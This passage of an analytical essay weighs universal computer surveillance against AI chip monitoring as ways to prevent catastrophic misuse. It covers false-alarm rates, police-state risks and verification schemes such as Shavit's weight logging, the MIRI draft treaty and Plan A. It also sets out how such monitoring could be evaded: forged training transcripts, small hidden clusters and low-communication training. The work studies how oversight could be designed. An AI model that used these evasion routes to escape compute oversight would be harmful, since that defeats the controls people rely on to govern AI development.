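The strongest reply to these difficulties is that they come from a time when people had to do the reviewing. Bruce Schneier (2025), in *AI and Spying*, distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which records what they say. Computers made mass surveillance cheap long ago, but mass spying remained impractical because people had to listen to the conversations and interpret them. AI can now summarise millions of conversations and sort them by topic, and a government can run as many copies as it can afford. Schneier, who also co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets*, means this as a warning, but it is also an argument that the scheme could work.

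Suppose a good AI model then checks everyone who was flagged, confirming 99 per cent of the real offenders and clearing 99 per cent of the innocent people. The 5 million false alarms would fall to 50,000, and 980 of the 990 offenders would remain flagged. That is about 51 innocent people per offender, well within Bostrom's ratio, although the system would now miss 20 offenders instead of ten.

The improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms concern people such as security testers and vaccine researchers, whose legitimate work looks exactly like an attack when monitored from inside a computer. The second model, given the same text, flags all 500,000 of them again, along with 45,000 of the others. That leaves more than 550 innocent people per offender. A more capable model can't fix this, because the text doesn't contain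 the information needed to distinguish these people from attackers.

The authority could get that information by watching the person as well as the computer. Cameras like those in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon could show whether someone who had asked about viruses was handling laboratory equipment. They would also get around encryption. Cameras could help a great deal with biological attacks, which require weeks of visible work, but less with hacking, which a model can do unattended.

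AI therefore weakens the objection that monitoring would take too many people. Better sensors weaken the objection that it couldn't establish intent, but they do so by observing more than computers. A regime that monitored only computers would probably accuse too many innocent people, and one accurate enough to avoid this would also have to observe much of what people do away from their computers.

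### States that refuse to take part

A central body would need authority over governments as well as citizens. If one country with 1 per cent of the world's devices stayed out, 50 million computers would go unmonitored. If offenders were spread evenly, ten of the 1,000 would be in that country, doubling the number the monitor in the example misses. The real number would probably be higher, because offenders could move there or operate a computer there from abroad. Other states could cut their internet connections to the country, but that wouldn't stop a pathogen from crossing the border.

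States that joined would have reasons to cheat. "Every computer" includes those of armies and intelligence services, which governments would be very reluctant to open to a foreign inspector. Exempting them would leave out some of the organisations best able to build dangerous AI. National agencies could do the monitoring while the central body only audited them, but the auditors would still need enough access to check that each government was running the monitor everywhere and acting on its alarms, including alarms about its own allies.

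Governments also disagree about what a scanner should look for. Abelson and colleagues expect technology companies to end up complying with the demands of any country where they have substantial sales or staff, so one global scanner could easily turn into many national ones. Devices that cross borders make this worse. Abelson and colleagues ask whether a Chinese agent could set up a free Wi-Fi hotspot near foreign officials and route their connections through China, so that the scanners on their phones would follow Chinese rules.

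Bostrom doubts that the world can rely on voluntary agreement. Holdouts can delay a treaty for decades, and by the time one reluctant country joins, another may have changed its mind. He observes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would in theory suffice, though he doesn't recommend this.

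He also thinks states' ability to monitor their own citizens is growing much faster than effective global governance. If that continues, many countries could have intrusive national systems long before any central body can close the gaps between them. Their citizens would have given up privacy and still be exposed to attack from wherever monitoring was weakest.

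## Why would watching every computer lead to a police state?

A state that monitored every computer would see most of what its citizens write, read and watch. It would be a police state only if it also lacked effective legal limits on its power. Anyone making the objection therefore has to show either that monitoring would weaken those limits or that it would do serious harm even if they held. Some of the dangers come from monitoring itself and would exist even in a well-governed country, while others arise only if officials abuse the system, which good laws could make less likely.

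### What officials would see

A monitor for dangerous AI would have to read people's conversations with AI models to tell a student from an attacker. People also ask models about their illnesses, marriages, debts and politics. A law could require the monitor to keep everything on the device unless it raised an alarm, so officials would never see most people's conversations. But in the earlier example with 5 billion devices, false alarms would still send officials private material from 5 million innocent people.

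Warrants would offer less protection under universal monitoring than they usually do. Police normally need grounds for suspicion before a judge lets them search someone, but monitoring software would search everyone to find out whom to suspect. A judge could still decide whether a person may look at what the software has flagged. At ten minutes each, reviewing 5 million alarms a year would take about 470 judges, which is feasible for the whole world. If the monitor produced that many alarms every day, it would take about 170,000 judges, and they would probably approve nearly everything.

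### Acting before the crime

Deterrence doesn't work on the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", so the police have to stop them while they are still preparing. Better laws wouldn't remove this need, because it comes from the danger itself.

Ordinary law already lets the state intervene before any harm is done in some cases. People can go to prison for conspiracy, or for possessing explosives they haven't used. A ban on running a particular model would work the same way, since prosecutors would only have to prove that the model ran. Cases involving a legal model and a suspicious purpose are harder, because officials have to predict what somebody will do.

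Bostrom mentions that frightened governments without universal surveillance might jail anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Of every hundred people just above that threshold, about 99 would never have tried. None of them could prove their innocence, because the accusation would be about the future. This is partly an argument for surveillance, since better information would let the police detain fewer innocent people. What officials do with a prediction also matters. Pausing a computer and asking its owner for an explanation is a nuisance, whereas imprisoning people because of a forecast is typical of a police state.

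### Power over the overseers

An agency that monitors every computer could learn about the illnesses, affairs, sources and plans of the judges, legislators and journalists who should hold it to account. It could influence them without blackmail, because a legislator who knows that the agency could read her messages has a reason not to cut its budget. Parliament could exempt its members and the courts, but the exempt machines would then be a good place to run a forbidden model.

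Bostrom proposes that the system should operate only if several independent bodies agree. This would help, provided that none of them can use the system to spy on the others. The danger therefore depends a great deal on how the institutions are designed, and it grows over time if they are designed poorly, because an agency that has intimidated its overseers can then loosen the rules.

AI would remove another check on the state, its reliance on human staff. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that authoritarian regimes have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy. In East Germany, 1 per cent of the population served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. People in such a bureaucracy can leak documents or refuse orders, but AI agents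 might do neither and would be loyal to whoever controlled their training or instructions.

Barak imagines a US tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent could behave properly without knowing why it had been told to audit a particular person, whereas a human auditor who reads the news might notice the pattern. He adds that the public might never have heard about the NSA's overreach if its contractor Edward Snowden hadn't leaked documents in 2013. Using AI to review the alarms would make universal monitoring affordable, but it would also replace the employees who might expose its abuse.

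Barak also thinks AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance. An auditing program could check every search officials made, which no human inspector could do. He argues that safeguards needn't be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because it has to operate on such a large scale. But an agency that wanted to control a parliament would only need to watch a few hundred people, and imperfect safeguards could easily miss that.

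### New uses for the same system

The vulnerable world hypothesis justifies surveillance only for a narrow purpose, which Bostrom describes as suppressing acts that a very large majority of the population strongly disapproves of. Yet he suggests that his High-tech Panopticon could pay for itself through the savings from using it against ordinary crime. A government that had paid for such a system would find it hard to explain why the police couldn't use it to solve a murder. The government could then extend it to tax fraud and unpaid debts, and each extension might seem reasonable to most voters.

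Governments already use surveillance systems for a variety of purposes. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), Jon Penney and Bruce Schneier describe Lao Duan, a Chinese citizen whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised his face at a major intersection, and an electronic billboard displayed his name, photograph and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy. Penney and Schneier also cite a report that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of AI to track immigrants, dissidents, journalists and protesters.

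The danger that monitoring will be put to new uses depends more on law than the other dangers discussed here, since a legislature can forbid those uses and courts can exclude evidence from them. The technology itself does little to prevent them. Unlike a photocopier that recognises banknotes, a monitor that can interpret text can search for anything described to it. Changing its target from pathogens to protests might take only a software update.

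### Self-censorship

People may also change their behaviour simply because they know that somebody could be watching. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for this in Wikipedia's readership before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents about the NSA's internet surveillance. He took a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", found 48 matching articles, and added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

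The article on Hamas skewed the overall figures because its readership soared during two wars in Gaza. Monthly views of the other 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013. They then fell at once by about 694,000, or 24 per cent, and kept declining by about 26,000 a month. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15 per cent at the time, so only about 9 percentage points of the immediate drop seem specific to the terrorism articles.

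The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. With the Hamas article included, the immediate drop was larger but the long-term trend didn't change significantly. There was also no true control group, because the news could reach anyone who used the internet. Penney cites one study that found Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent, and another that found changes in Bing users' privacy behaviour faded quickly. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly below the midpoint.

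So the effect was probably real but modest. It matters for the police-state objection because reading these articles was legal and the readers had little reason to expect punishment. A country with good laws could have the same problem, especially if its citizens didn't trust the laws. A monitor inside everyone's computer would be much more intrusive than anything Wikipedia's readers had learned about, which suggests a larger effect, though it may fade. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

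In a 2026 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, Penney argues that surveillance has a stronger effect when it is personalised, when it is backed by an authority, and when people are uncertain. He and Schneier fear that AI will combine all of these and prevent moral progress. Their examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, which many people came to accept while both were still illegal. Attitudes could change only because some people broke the law and others saw that little harm came of it, and perfect enforcement would have prevented that.

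A monitor that looked only for weapons of mass destruction would leave such experiments alone, so this argument depends on the system being put to new uses, or on people fearing that it will be. Bostrom acknowledges that ubiquitous surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on every aspect of life, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. People who thought everything was on the record might become bland and conventional.

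The effects of intense surveillance can outlast the state that carried it out. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) studied East German regions after reunification. The number of spies may have varied between places for reasons that also affected the local economy, so they compared areas on either side of administrative borders and used features of the Stasi's organisation that affected the number of spies. People in areas that had had more spies trusted each other and public institutions less, earned less and were more likely to be unemployed. An earlier version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2016), also found that more people had moved away from these areas during the 1990s and 2000s.

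These results may not fully apply to software. The Stasi recruited people's colleagues, neighbours and friends, so East Germans had good reason to become suspicious of one another. Monitoring software wouldn't give people that reason, but it could still damage their trust in institutions. It would also cover everybody, whereas the Stasi had to choose whom to watch.

### What happens to opposition

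People who want to change a government have to find each other and plan before they are strong enough to act openly, so a government that can stop terrorists while they are preparing can also stop political organisers. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes how Chinese officials can use surveillance data to anticipate protests and suppress opposition in advance.

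Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, explains why surveillance is valuable to a dictator. Frightened citizens hide their opinions, so the government doesn't know who its most determined opponents are. It can't arrest only them, and mass repression is costly and may provoke a revolt. It therefore spends money on welfare and other public goods to keep moderate citizens from joining the radicals. Surveillance lets the government identify and arrest the radicals, which is cheaper than keeping everybody content.

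To test this, Xu used China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached some places earlier than others. Its first phase consisted mainly of population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance. After 2005, public security spending grew 11.6 per cent more in counties where that phase was complete than in other counties. A second statistical method gives 3.6 per cent, which Xu treats as a lower bound. Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance.

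In the second phase, about 660 pilot counties received street cameras in three waves. These counties then had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others, compared with an average of 0.13 per county, so the number nearly doubled. The result held when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is unusually intense. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that the authorities may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but couldn't tell which.

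The prisoner figures are better evidence of repression than the spending figures, because some of that spending may just have paid for running the surveillance. But the prisoner figures cover only the cases that a US government commission recorded.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether AI surveillance reduces unrest. They combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest with nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After local unrest, police forces bought more high-resolution cameras and more facial-recognition AI, with the largest increase in AI purchases in the following quarter.

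The police buy this technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing later unrest across places would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at the weather, which affects whether people protest. Weather that normally encouraged unrest had a smaller effect where the police had accumulated more AI. AI bought by other parts of the government made no such difference, which suggests that the cause was police use rather than local wealth or technical sophistication. Police forces that had bought more AI also hired fewer officers afterwards, which fits Barak's worry about a state that needs fewer people to obey it.

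The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of a first contract that followed local unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software products, and it became about three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments could then buy better surveillance tools than they could have developed themselves. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

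### What carries over to democracies

The Chinese studies show what surveillance can do for a government that already wants to suppress its opponents and faces no independent courts, but not that surveillance turns a democracy into such a government. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships and points out that the Snowden leaks led to a retreat from surveillance in the West. In 2015 the US Congress restricted the NSA's collection of telephone records. Elected leaders also learn what citizens think from elections and a free press, so they have less need to spy to find out.

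The American correction depended on a leak, a free press and a legislature willing to confront the agency. Universal device monitoring could weaken the press and the legislature, and leave potential leakers with less privacy. No democracy has tried monitoring on this scale, so nobody knows whether its courts and elections would survive it. The Wikipedia study, the most direct evidence from mainly democratic countries, found a change in reading habits, which is far from a police state.

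For a democracy, the Chinese evidence mainly shows how much a future authoritarian government would gain by inheriting the system. If a country has a 1 per cent chance each year of electing leaders who want to stay in power illegally, the chance that this happens at least once in fifty years is about 39 per cent. Many such leaders would fail or lose a later election if they had no monitoring system, but an inherited one could let them identify their opponents on their first day in office.

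### When a police state becomes permanent

Police states have ended before. Nazi Germany lost a war, and East Germany collapsed when its citizens protested and left for richer, freer West Germany. Some people in the existential risk debate worry about a regime that could never end.

Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent blighting" of its potential to realise value. A worldwide regime that kept humanity poor, cruel or ignorant for the rest of its existence would meet the second part of this definition, even if nobody died.

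Universal monitoring could make a police state more durable. Bostrom admits that better means of social control could protect despots from rebellion. AI could also do the work of officials who might otherwise defect. If every country must take part in the monitoring, the world may need a strong global authority, which Bostrom acknowledges would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. There would also be no free country left to defeat the regime or show its subjects a better life.

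Surveillance could therefore reduce one existential risk and increase another. To illustrate this trade-off with the earlier numerical examples, suppose also that a global monitoring regime has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming permanently totalitarian, or about 10 per cent over a century.

In the example with 8,000 would-be attackers, monitoring that intercepts 99.9 per cent of attempts raises civilisation's chance of surviving a century from practically nil to 45 per cent. Its chance of surviving and also avoiding permanent totalitarianism is about 41 per cent. In the milder example, with 80 attackers who each have a very small chance of success, the risk of a catastrophe over the century is only about 8 per cent without any monitoring. Monitoring would replace that risk with a 10 per cent risk of permanent totalitarianism.

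The case for surveillance is weaker if humanity could recover from the catastrophe. An event at Bostrom's threshold for devastation would be horrifying but would leave nearly 7 billion people alive. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future might accept a considerable risk of such an event to avoid a small risk of a permanent dictatorship. Others would reject this reasoning because they would rather live under a dictatorship than die.

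The 0.1 per cent is a guess, and there is no historical evidence about permanent regimes. Even a government without foreign enemies could split, decay or lose control of its technology. So a "permanent" regime might last only a few centuries, which would be terrible but not necessarily an existential catastrophe.

### The case for surveillance

Surveillance has benefits even if nobody ever invents a black-ball technology. Bostrom expects that the fall in crime could make it easier for strangers to trust and trade with each other. Surveillance could also allow milder punishments. If the police catch one thief in ten, a ten-month sentence works out to an average of one month in prison per theft. If they catch every thief, a one-month sentence gives the same average and probably deters better. A global authority might also prevent wars between countries and reduce military spending.

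These gains are large, but most of them require the police to use the system against ordinary crime. Anyone who cites them in the system's favor therefore can't also promise that it will be used only to prevent mass destruction. Better control at home doesn't necessarily bring peace between states. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest interstate wars depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

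Defenders can also argue that oversight makes abuse much less likely. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building a system that does its official job well and is somewhat resistant to other uses. But he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns about compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities could activate only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed that rule scrupulously for years, the cameras would still be there for a later government that ignored it.

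The most direct reply to the police-state objection is that refusing surveillance might not preserve freedom. If an attack that killed millions would bring emergency rule and the hastily built system that Bostrom fears, the choice is between careful surveillance now and harsh surveillance later. Barak, by contrast, thinks Americans have always accepted some danger in exchange for freedom, and that a country with two oceans, thousands of nuclear weapons and an enormous military budget is safe enough to keep doing so. That is a good answer to threats from foreign armies, but oceans and nuclear weapons offer little protection against a pathogen made by someone who doesn't mind dying.

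The emergency argument depends on how likely the attack is. If half of all catastrophes led to a permanent dictatorship, a society without monitoring in the milder example would face about a 4 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship over the century, compared with 10 per cent for a society with it. With 8,000 capable attackers, the first catastrophe would probably come within months, so delaying monitoring would protect little freedom.

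## How would monitoring only AI chips work?

A regime that monitored only AI chips would track the chips that make large training runs possible, inspect the places that hold them, and ask for evidence of what they had computed. It wouldn't need to look inside anyone's laptop. No country operates such a regime today, although governments already control some chip sales. Researchers have designed much of the rest on paper, and two detailed proposals explain how the United States and China could run such a regime together.

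### Why chips are easier to watch than computers

Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies supply most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make efficient training chips. China is building its own supply chain, so a monitoring regime without China would miss a growing share of production.

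AI chips are also expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each, so most buyers are data-centre operators, who have to keep inventories anyway. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The earlier figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s is 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them draws as much power as a small city. But sixteen draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home electric-car chargers, and nobody would notice them from outside.

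The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to monitor AI chips. Governments can control where the chips go, or they can have manufacturers modify them to report or restrict their own use. Most proposals combine the two.

### From the factory to the data centre

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a new AI chip. Cameras and inspectors at the factory count the wafers, the discs of silicon that hold the unfinished processors, so the authority knows how many chips to expect. Other companies then cut the wafers and package the processors with memory. Shavit would hold each company responsible for anything that disappeared while in its possession. Each finished chip has a permanent serial number.

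The seller may sell chips only to approved customers, and the authority records each chip's serial number and the customer's name in a directory. Scher and colleagues' draft requires an owner to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving a chip. A broken chip stays in the directory until somebody certifies its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap and keep them.

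Inspectors then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. They check that the owner still has each one, look for signs of tampering and read its log. An owner who doesn't want foreign inspectors in the building can send the chip to a neutral site instead.

A chip could also prove its location remotely, for example by sending a signed reply to a nearby server that times the exchange. A reply that comes back within a millisecond must have come from less than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, notes that physical inspections could start immediately but require access to the data centre.

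All this shows who has the chips and where they are, but not whether the owner used them to train a forbidden model or to forecast the weather.

### Shavit's design

Shavit proposed a way to find out what the chips had done without making developers reveal their secrets. In a large training run, each chip's memory holds some of the model's weights, which change at every step. The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in his calculations, and copy those weights to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that changes completely if even one weight is different, and keep the hash where the owner couldn't alter it. An inspector would learn nothing about the model from the hash, but the owner could no longer pass off different weights as the original.

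The owner would also have to keep a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. This information almost completely determines the final weights, so repeating the training from a genuine transcript should produce the weights that the chip recorded.

Repeating the whole run to check this would take as much computation as the original. The inspectors would instead choose a few pairs of successive intermediate versions of the model, retrain from the earlier version in each pair and see whether the result was very close to the later one. Small differences between machines prevent an exact match. They would do this on a cluster that both sides trusted and that had no connection to the outside world. The inspectors would find out whether the run broke a rule, but wouldn't take away the data or the weights. The rule could limit the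 size of the run, ban certain training data or set a maximum score on a test of dangerous skills.

A big training run uses many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finishing a run of 10²⁵ operations in a month would take about 1,300 of them, or one in 7,800. About 95 per cent of those would have recorded at least one copy of their weights. If inspectors examined 19,000 random chips a month, or about 232,000 a year, they would have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

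Shavit promises to catch only runs of at least twice the legal limit, because weights that a chip recorded before the run passed the limit don't prove a violation. The inspection work grows in proportion to the number of chips in the world and shrinks in proportion to the size of the run. With a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same world would need about 2,300 inspectors, still far fewer than the 2 million investigators in the earlier example of daily checks on every computer.

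### The problems Shavit left open

The most serious gap is that in 2023 nobody knew a provably secure way to detect a forged transcript. Researchers had already broken methods for an easier version of the problem. This version is harder because the cheat knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more computing power on the forgery than on the training run itself. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before the run starts, when they can't know which weights the chips will record. But he doesn't see an obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts and so produces its training data during the run. The gap matters more now because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

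AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these from AI training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging, though a cheat could then train on the exempt chips. Older chips lack the necessary security features, and an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat even good security features. He therefore wants inspectors to examine the hardware rather than rely on remote reports alone.

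His system also can't control copies of a model once someone has trained it. Controlling them would mean policing personal computers, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", so he concentrates on preventing anyone from creating the model.

### Methods that researchers have added

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes needs special-purpose verification hardware in every data centre. It also needs one further data centre, a larger version of Shavit's trusted cluster, that all sides have checked and that can process secret material without revealing it.

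The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists several ways to check what happens inside a known data centre. Operators could log their chips' activity for later audit, and inspectors could repeat a fraction of the work on trusted machines. Inspectors could also classify the work from outside by its power use and network traffic.

Checking a fraction of the computations can be enough because a large training run involves so many of them. Suppose an operator falsifies 1,000 records and an inspector repeats a random 1 per cent of all the work. The chance that the inspector misses every false record is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. This assumes that the inspector can recognise a false record, and how to do that still needs research.

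Shavit's method depends on firmware that many existing chips don't have. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes putting taps on the network cables instead. The taps record what goes in and out of the servers, and a separate auditing environment recomputes some of it and issues a report in a format both sides have agreed on. The inspecting country has to be confident that the report is accurate, and the operator has to be confident that it reveals nothing beyond what they agreed to. Neither has to trust the other's chips, because the system relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical surveillance. A companion article, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, calls the design a working draft and invites experts to find its mistakes. The designer hopes eventually to use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show mathematically that a computation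 followed certain rules without disclosing the data, but they aren't yet practical for this.

Another approach is to make training impractical rather than detect it. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge updates, while a chip that answers questions sends out only text. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore treats the connections between chips as a useful point for enforcement. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and an update takes one byte per weight. Over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second, each update would take about 28 hours to send, and the updates for 100,000 training steps would take more than 300 years. The same link would carry a question and its answer in less than a millisecond.

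Training methods that communicate less could undermine limits on links. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* uses DiLoCo as its test case. This algorithm lets groups of chips work alone and share results only occasionally. Sharing every 100 steps, for instance, would cut the communication time in the example from 300 years to about three, and compressing the updates could cut it further. Limits on links are therefore more useful alongside inspections than as a replacement for them.

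### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They think artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like today's knowledge. Their draft agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building it for as long as necessary, possibly decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs it.

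The draft would not restrict training runs below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data, use only methods from an approved list and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, except those authorised for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would ban training models that people can already download. Scher and colleagues want a safety margin because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous.

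To enforce the limits, countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Chips would count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or work on the same task. Companies could keep their data centres and chips, but inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor them continuously. If the inspectors couldn't establish what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

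The number 16 comes from the training limits. At an assumed 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s do about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in about 18 days and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues allow for a more efficient cheat, who doubles the chips' speed by using less precise numbers and reaches 50 per cent utilisation. That cheat would need 7.3 days and two years respectively. Either way, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could easily break the reporting rule but would need years to break the ban.

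Larger hidden clusters are a bigger problem. The following table uses 40 per cent utilisation and leaves out the power needed for cooling.

| Number of H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues' view of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 125 MW | 7 hours | easy |
| 10,000 | 12.5 MW | 3 days | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.25 MW | 29 days | unclear |
| 100 | 125 kW | 10 months | quite difficult below this size |
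| 16 | 20 kW | 5 years | no need, since the draft allows them |

Someone with a few hundred chips could break the ban within months, and power use might not reveal the chips. Countries would have to find them through sales records, informants and inspections of suspicious sites. How long such a regime would last depends largely on how many chips escaped detection and what people could do with them.

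The draft does much less about models that already exist. It limits further training of them to 10²³ operations, but 16 unmonitored H100s could do that much in about six months, or in ten weeks if used more efficiently. Sixteen H100s also have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, ten times what a compressed Qwen3-235B takes up, so their owner could run most current open-weight models. Scher and colleagues want an agreement before developers train any model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, since controlling the use of such a model would require more invasive measures.

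### Limits on research

A fixed limit on training operations allows more capable models as algorithms improve. With the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in about two years. The coalition could keep lowering the limits, but ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues call monitoring those computers morally undesirable and doubt that it would be possible.

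So the draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on improving AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would classify such work as either controlled or prohibited. Researchers could do controlled work under supervision, but countries couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general capabilities.

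Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical. But top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a new approach unnoticed. I think a ban would slow research considerably, since most scientists want legal jobs and an audience for their work. The ban is much less likely to stop research entirely, because inspectors can't track ideas the way they track chips.

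### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published a different plan for the same two countries. *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, is a recommendation and not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Executive summary*, the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1 describes a plan in which each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The whole world then stops training new models for a time, though people can keep using the old ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule called Total Research Transparency, which requires the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short outside summary, AI then grows rapidly in the early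 2030s. In the mid-2030s, developers pause when AI reaches the level of a human genius so they can work on making it safe, and they later deploy millions of such systems.

Plan A would also end the release of new open-weight models. Algorithms could still be published, because using one to produce a powerful model takes a large cluster, and the two governments would be monitoring the clusters.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip tracking is supposed to make the deal "trustless", meaning that neither country could cheat even if it wanted to. Both would tell their chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors. All chips, old and new, would go to secure data centres that each side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says controlling the supply would be easy, because every important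 designer and factory is in the US, China or a country dependent on one of them. It says finding existing chips would be only slightly harder, which seems optimistic for small clusters, given Scher and colleagues' doubts about finding 1,000 chips.

According to the outside summary, 98.5 per cent of chips would be tracked. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, write that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results, so there would be no global regulator. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial verification hardware at less than $10 billion, with perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent added to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site.

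Much of this technology doesn't exist yet. The outside summary estimates that developing it would take one to two years. Scher and colleagues are similarly hopeful about adding security to existing chips once governments have located them. But they expect reliable built-in mechanisms to take two to five years, plus the time to make the new chips. Until then, they would rely on inspectors at the sites or switch the chips off.

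Plan A also gives each country a way to halt the other's computing, called "mutually assured compute destruction". China would put data centres in Canada, and the United States would put some in Mongolia, where the rival could destroy them if the deal broke down. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because submarines and other hidden weapons would survive a first attack and could retaliate. A data centre next to the enemy has no such protection, so a government that feared losing its own might strike first, perhaps because of a false alarm. He also thinks the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries. He accepts that large data centres and chip factories are relatively easy to observe, but his objection is political, and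 better verification technology wouldn't answer it.

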